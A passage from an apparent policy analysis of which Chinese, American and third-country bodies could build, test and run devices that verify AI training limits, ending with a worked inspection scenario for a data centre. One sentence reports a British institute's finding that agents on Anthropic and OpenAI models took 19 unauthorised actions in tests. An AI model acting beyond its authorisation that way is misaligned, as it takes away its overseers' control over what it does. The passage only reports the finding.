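The existing system for security certificates wouldn't help much either. About 30 countries, including the United States and Singapore, recognise one another's certificates under an arrangement called the Common Criteria, but China isn't a member.

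WAICO suits Beijing better than any other international body. China proposed it and hosts its headquarters in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). It had 29 founding members in July, including China, and 38 by November, when China became the first to ratify the agreement, according to the financial news outlet Yicai.

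Washington would very probably refuse to rely on WAICO. No G7 or EU country signed at the launch, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*, and the members include Russia, Iran and Cuba. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, invited the United States to join shortly before the Shenzhen summit, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. But some in Washington see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American initiative to protect AI and chip supply chains from China.

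Beijing has not presented WAICO as an inspection body either. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists WAICO's priorities as building AI capacity in developing countries, matching technology suppliers with users, and supporting the UN. Most of WAICO's members have limited technical capabilities. Its Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could add inspectors later. Iran has already proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. But in November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the global South.

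WAICO might still help monitor Chinese training outside China. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil are members, and all three are on Washington's list of places where chips might be diverted. If a limit covered rented data centres, someone would have to persuade those governments to report large training runs, and they might be more willing to do so through an organisation they had joined than at Washington's request.

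### A new agency

The two governments could design a new agency to meet their own demands, with equal votes and staff from both countries. China has let treaty inspectors into hundreds of chemical plants, so inspection by an international body would be familiar.

The agency wouldn't need to include the whole world at first. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina, which distrusted each other's nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency to account for nuclear material. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. A Chinese-American version would give Beijing the equality it asks for, but it would also put Americans inside Chinese data centres. Beijing could avoid that by insisting on staff from other countries.

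A new agency would start with no engineers and would have to recruit them from a small number of companies and laboratories, many in the two countries it would monitor. It might need several years to become useful, so the governments would probably have to lend it equipment and people at first.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, contains the most developed plan for such an agency. A shared technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks under an Executive Council of the United States and China. The draft also supports separate verification by the two countries, so each could collect its own evidence if it suspected the technical body had missed something.

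Once owners had moved their chips to monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The technical body would later develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips, which would reduce the need for visits.

This would be an enormous job because the draft's limits are so low. It bans training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the limit in the chip-quota example, and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴. At 40% of their speed, 1,000 chips that can each do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second would reach the ban in:

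10²⁴ / (1,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks

The technical body would therefore have to watch many fairly small groups of chips. If the two governments used the same institutions but set the limit at 10²⁷, the body could concentrate on the largest data centres.

China might like having an equal seat on the Council and no outside majority to outvote it. It might also accept separate national checks more readily than it did in the test ban talks, since it now has many more satellites. But the plan could fail if the shared body found nothing wrong and American investigators said China was cheating. The Council's two members would probably disagree about whom to believe, so the draft would need a way to settle the disagreement, such as rerunning the job in question on equipment from both sides.

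Cai Cuihong would presumably object to a two-member council, since she opposes leaving AI governance to a few powers. Scher and colleagues expect the Council to expand, but they argue that a small membership makes the agreement easier to change. They're probably right, and rules for AI would need to change often. China could ask for a larger assembly that received reports and approved the budget but couldn't block technical updates.

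### Operators from a third country

Singapore looks like the strongest candidate to provide an operator. It has an AI safety institute, it has already tested models with the Beijing Academy of AI, and Dong names it among the places whose scientists should help design verification. Both governments could find reasons to distrust it, because it trades heavily with China and lets American warships use its naval base, but they may not find a more neutral candidate.

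Singapore might reasonably decline a verification role, because it is small enough for either China or the United States to threaten. If Singaporean inspectors accused a Chinese company of hiding AI training, Beijing could restrict trade. If they cleared the company, Congress could ask why Washington had trusted a country that the November chip rule treats as a diversion risk.

Switzerland has a long history of hosting talks, including those on AI in 2024, but Beijing would have good reason not to buy a verification device there. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened encryption machines to more than 100 governments. China was not a customer, but a Chinese security official could cite the case when warning that a neutral country's device might contain an American backdoor. Switzerland may be more useful as the site of a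 shared data centre, where both governments could guard the building and examine everything in it.

Among WAICO's members, Kazakhstan already hosts a nuclear fuel reserve for the International Atomic Energy Agency. That gives it experience of holding something valuable for an international body, but it would need to hire technical staff. Malaysia has a conflict of interest because it could lose business if inspectors found that Chinese tenants in its data centres were breaking the rules.

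A team of inspectors from several countries would be harder to pressure than a team from one country. The two governments could start with a list of 12 countries and let each side strike out four, leaving at least four from which the agency could recruit. China can already reject individual chemical weapons inspectors, so it might ask for the same right under an AI agreement. Rejections would need a limit, or a host country could leave the agency with no inspectors to send.

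### American and British institutes, and private firms

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the obvious American validator. It has arrangements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Asia Society says it has more expertise in such testing than any other part of the government.

Beijing would have several objections to CAISI as an operator. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip export controls. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. Officials later reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. Even a Chinese engineer who respected CAISI's work could doubt that it would be free to report a result Washington disliked. CAISI could still test devices for Washington while a Chinese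 body did the same for Beijing.

Britain's AI Security Institute has a better chance of helping with design. It has approached Chinese organisations before, and Britain invited China to the first AI safety summit in 2023 despite criticism. Dong, a scholar in Beijing, was willing to begin the August article with the institute's finding that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unauthorised actions during tests. But that finding mainly embarrassed American companies, and a British finding against DeepSeek might be less welcome.

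Britain is also a close intelligence partner of the United States, and China has had a bad experience with British testing. From 2010, a centre that Huawei paid for and British intelligence oversaw examined the company's equipment and source code. In 2020 Britain banned Huawei from its 5G networks after new American sanctions. Chinese officials could conclude that opening its products to inspectors did little to protect Huawei.

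Private firms have most of the working prototypes. Amodo and Lucid Computing could license or publish a design without entering a Chinese data centre, but the more money they take from Washington, the harder that design will be for Beijing to accept. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support this kind of work. The design would be easier for Beijing to accept if a Chinese institute joined before it was finished.

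In the table, "documented" means published facts about the body support the judgement, "inferred" means China's conduct or stated positions make it likely, and "speculative" means it is a reasonable guess with little evidence. None of the entries is an official Chinese position.

| Candidate | Build | Test | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA itself | No, it had no staff of its own in 2025 (documented) | Could nominate testers (inferred) | No, for the same reason (documented) |
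| Tsinghua, Beijing Academy of AI | Yes, in a joint team (inferred) | Yes, for Beijing (inferred) | Only alongside a foreign operator (speculative) |
| CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Possibly (speculative) | They test models (documented), and might test devices (speculative) | Only alongside a foreign operator (speculative) |
| Concordia AI | No (inferred) | Advice only (inferred) | No (inferred) |
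| CNCERT/CC, state testing centres | Unlikely (speculative) | Yes, for Beijing (inferred) | Could supply records to an operator (speculative) |
| China's nuclear weapons laboratory | Possibly (speculative) | Yes, for Beijing (speculative) | No (inferred) |
| UN bodies | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Could receive reports (speculative) |
| Standards bodies | Could write a specification (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |
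| WAICO | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Beijing might agree, but Washington wouldn't (inferred) |
| New treaty agency | Could commission a design (speculative) | Alongside national testers (speculative) | Yes (inferred) |
| Singapore | Yes, as a partner (inferred) | As an additional tester (speculative) | Yes, in a mixed team (speculative) |
| Switzerland | Doubtful (inferred) | As an additional tester (speculative) | Could host a shared site (speculative) |
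| CAISI, American laboratories | Yes, in a joint team (inferred) | Yes, for Washington (inferred) | Only if a Chinese body did the same in the United States (inferred) |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | In a joint team (speculative) | As an additional tester (speculative) | No (inferred) |
| Amodo, Lucid and similar firms | Yes, if China can examine and copy the design (inferred) | Advice only (speculative) | No (inferred) |

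### Checking that a data centre isn't training

Amodo lists "only being used for inference and not training" among the claims that verification might test. Inference means running a finished model. Suppose China makes this claim about a data centre in Guizhou with 20,000 chips, the United States makes it about a similar one in Texas, and the same rules apply to both.

Engineers from Tsinghua, an American university and Singapore could design a network tap together and publish the plans. Beijing could object if the Americans finished the design first and only then asked for comments. Amodo says it needs governments and companies to tell it which claims matter most, so Chinese engineers still have time to influence the work. Washington would have to license the whole project in advance, because an American engineer might otherwise break export rules by explaining a circuit to a Chinese colleague.

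CNCERT/CC then tests the device for China, and CAISI tests it for the United States, with help from Sandia. Either might suspect a component but not want to reveal how its experts would attack it. The agreement could let each side demand three replacements without giving a reason. After that, a side that still objected would have to show the flaw to the other or accept the device. This limit would keep a government that regretted the agreement from prolonging the tests indefinitely.

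A small agency with a Singaporean head runs the device. Chinese technicians install it in Guizhou while the agency's staff watch the cables, and each month the staff choose 300 entries from the data centre's log to rerun. Beijing would worry about false accusations. If an honest entry fails the check one time in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

A data centre that reports truthfully could expect about three false alarms a year. The staff should rerun every failed entry on a second machine with a different design. If the machines' errors are independent, an accurate entry fails on both one time in a million, and the monthly chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.03%.

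China would probably want to hear about a failure before the United States does, while Washington would want to hear immediately. One compromise is to give the host 72 hours to explain the failure before the same report goes to both governments. The host couldn't alter its records undetected during that time, because the agency would already have their fingerprints.

If the explanation was poor, the agency could check 900 entries the next month. If one entry in 500 were false, the larger sample would raise the chance of finding a false entry from 45% to more than 80%. China has resisted inspections that follow an accusation, and it might find a larger sample less insulting than a special visit.

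The data centre's owner would also need an order from someone with power over both the company and the security agencies. CNCERT/CC could vouch for the device, but it couldn't overrule the Ministry of State Security if one of its officers stopped the inspectors at the gate. Washington would want to see that order before opening the site in Texas.

Beijing would probably object most strongly to inspections of military data centres, and the Pentagon would want an exemption too. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed checks on AI in weapons. But if whole buildings were exempt, a company could move its training into one of them. The governments could instead exempt a fixed number of chips on each side. For example, 20,000 of the same chips as before would need about two years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ operations. Somebody would still have to confirm that the exempt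 sites held no more chips than allowed, perhaps by measuring their electricity supply from outside.
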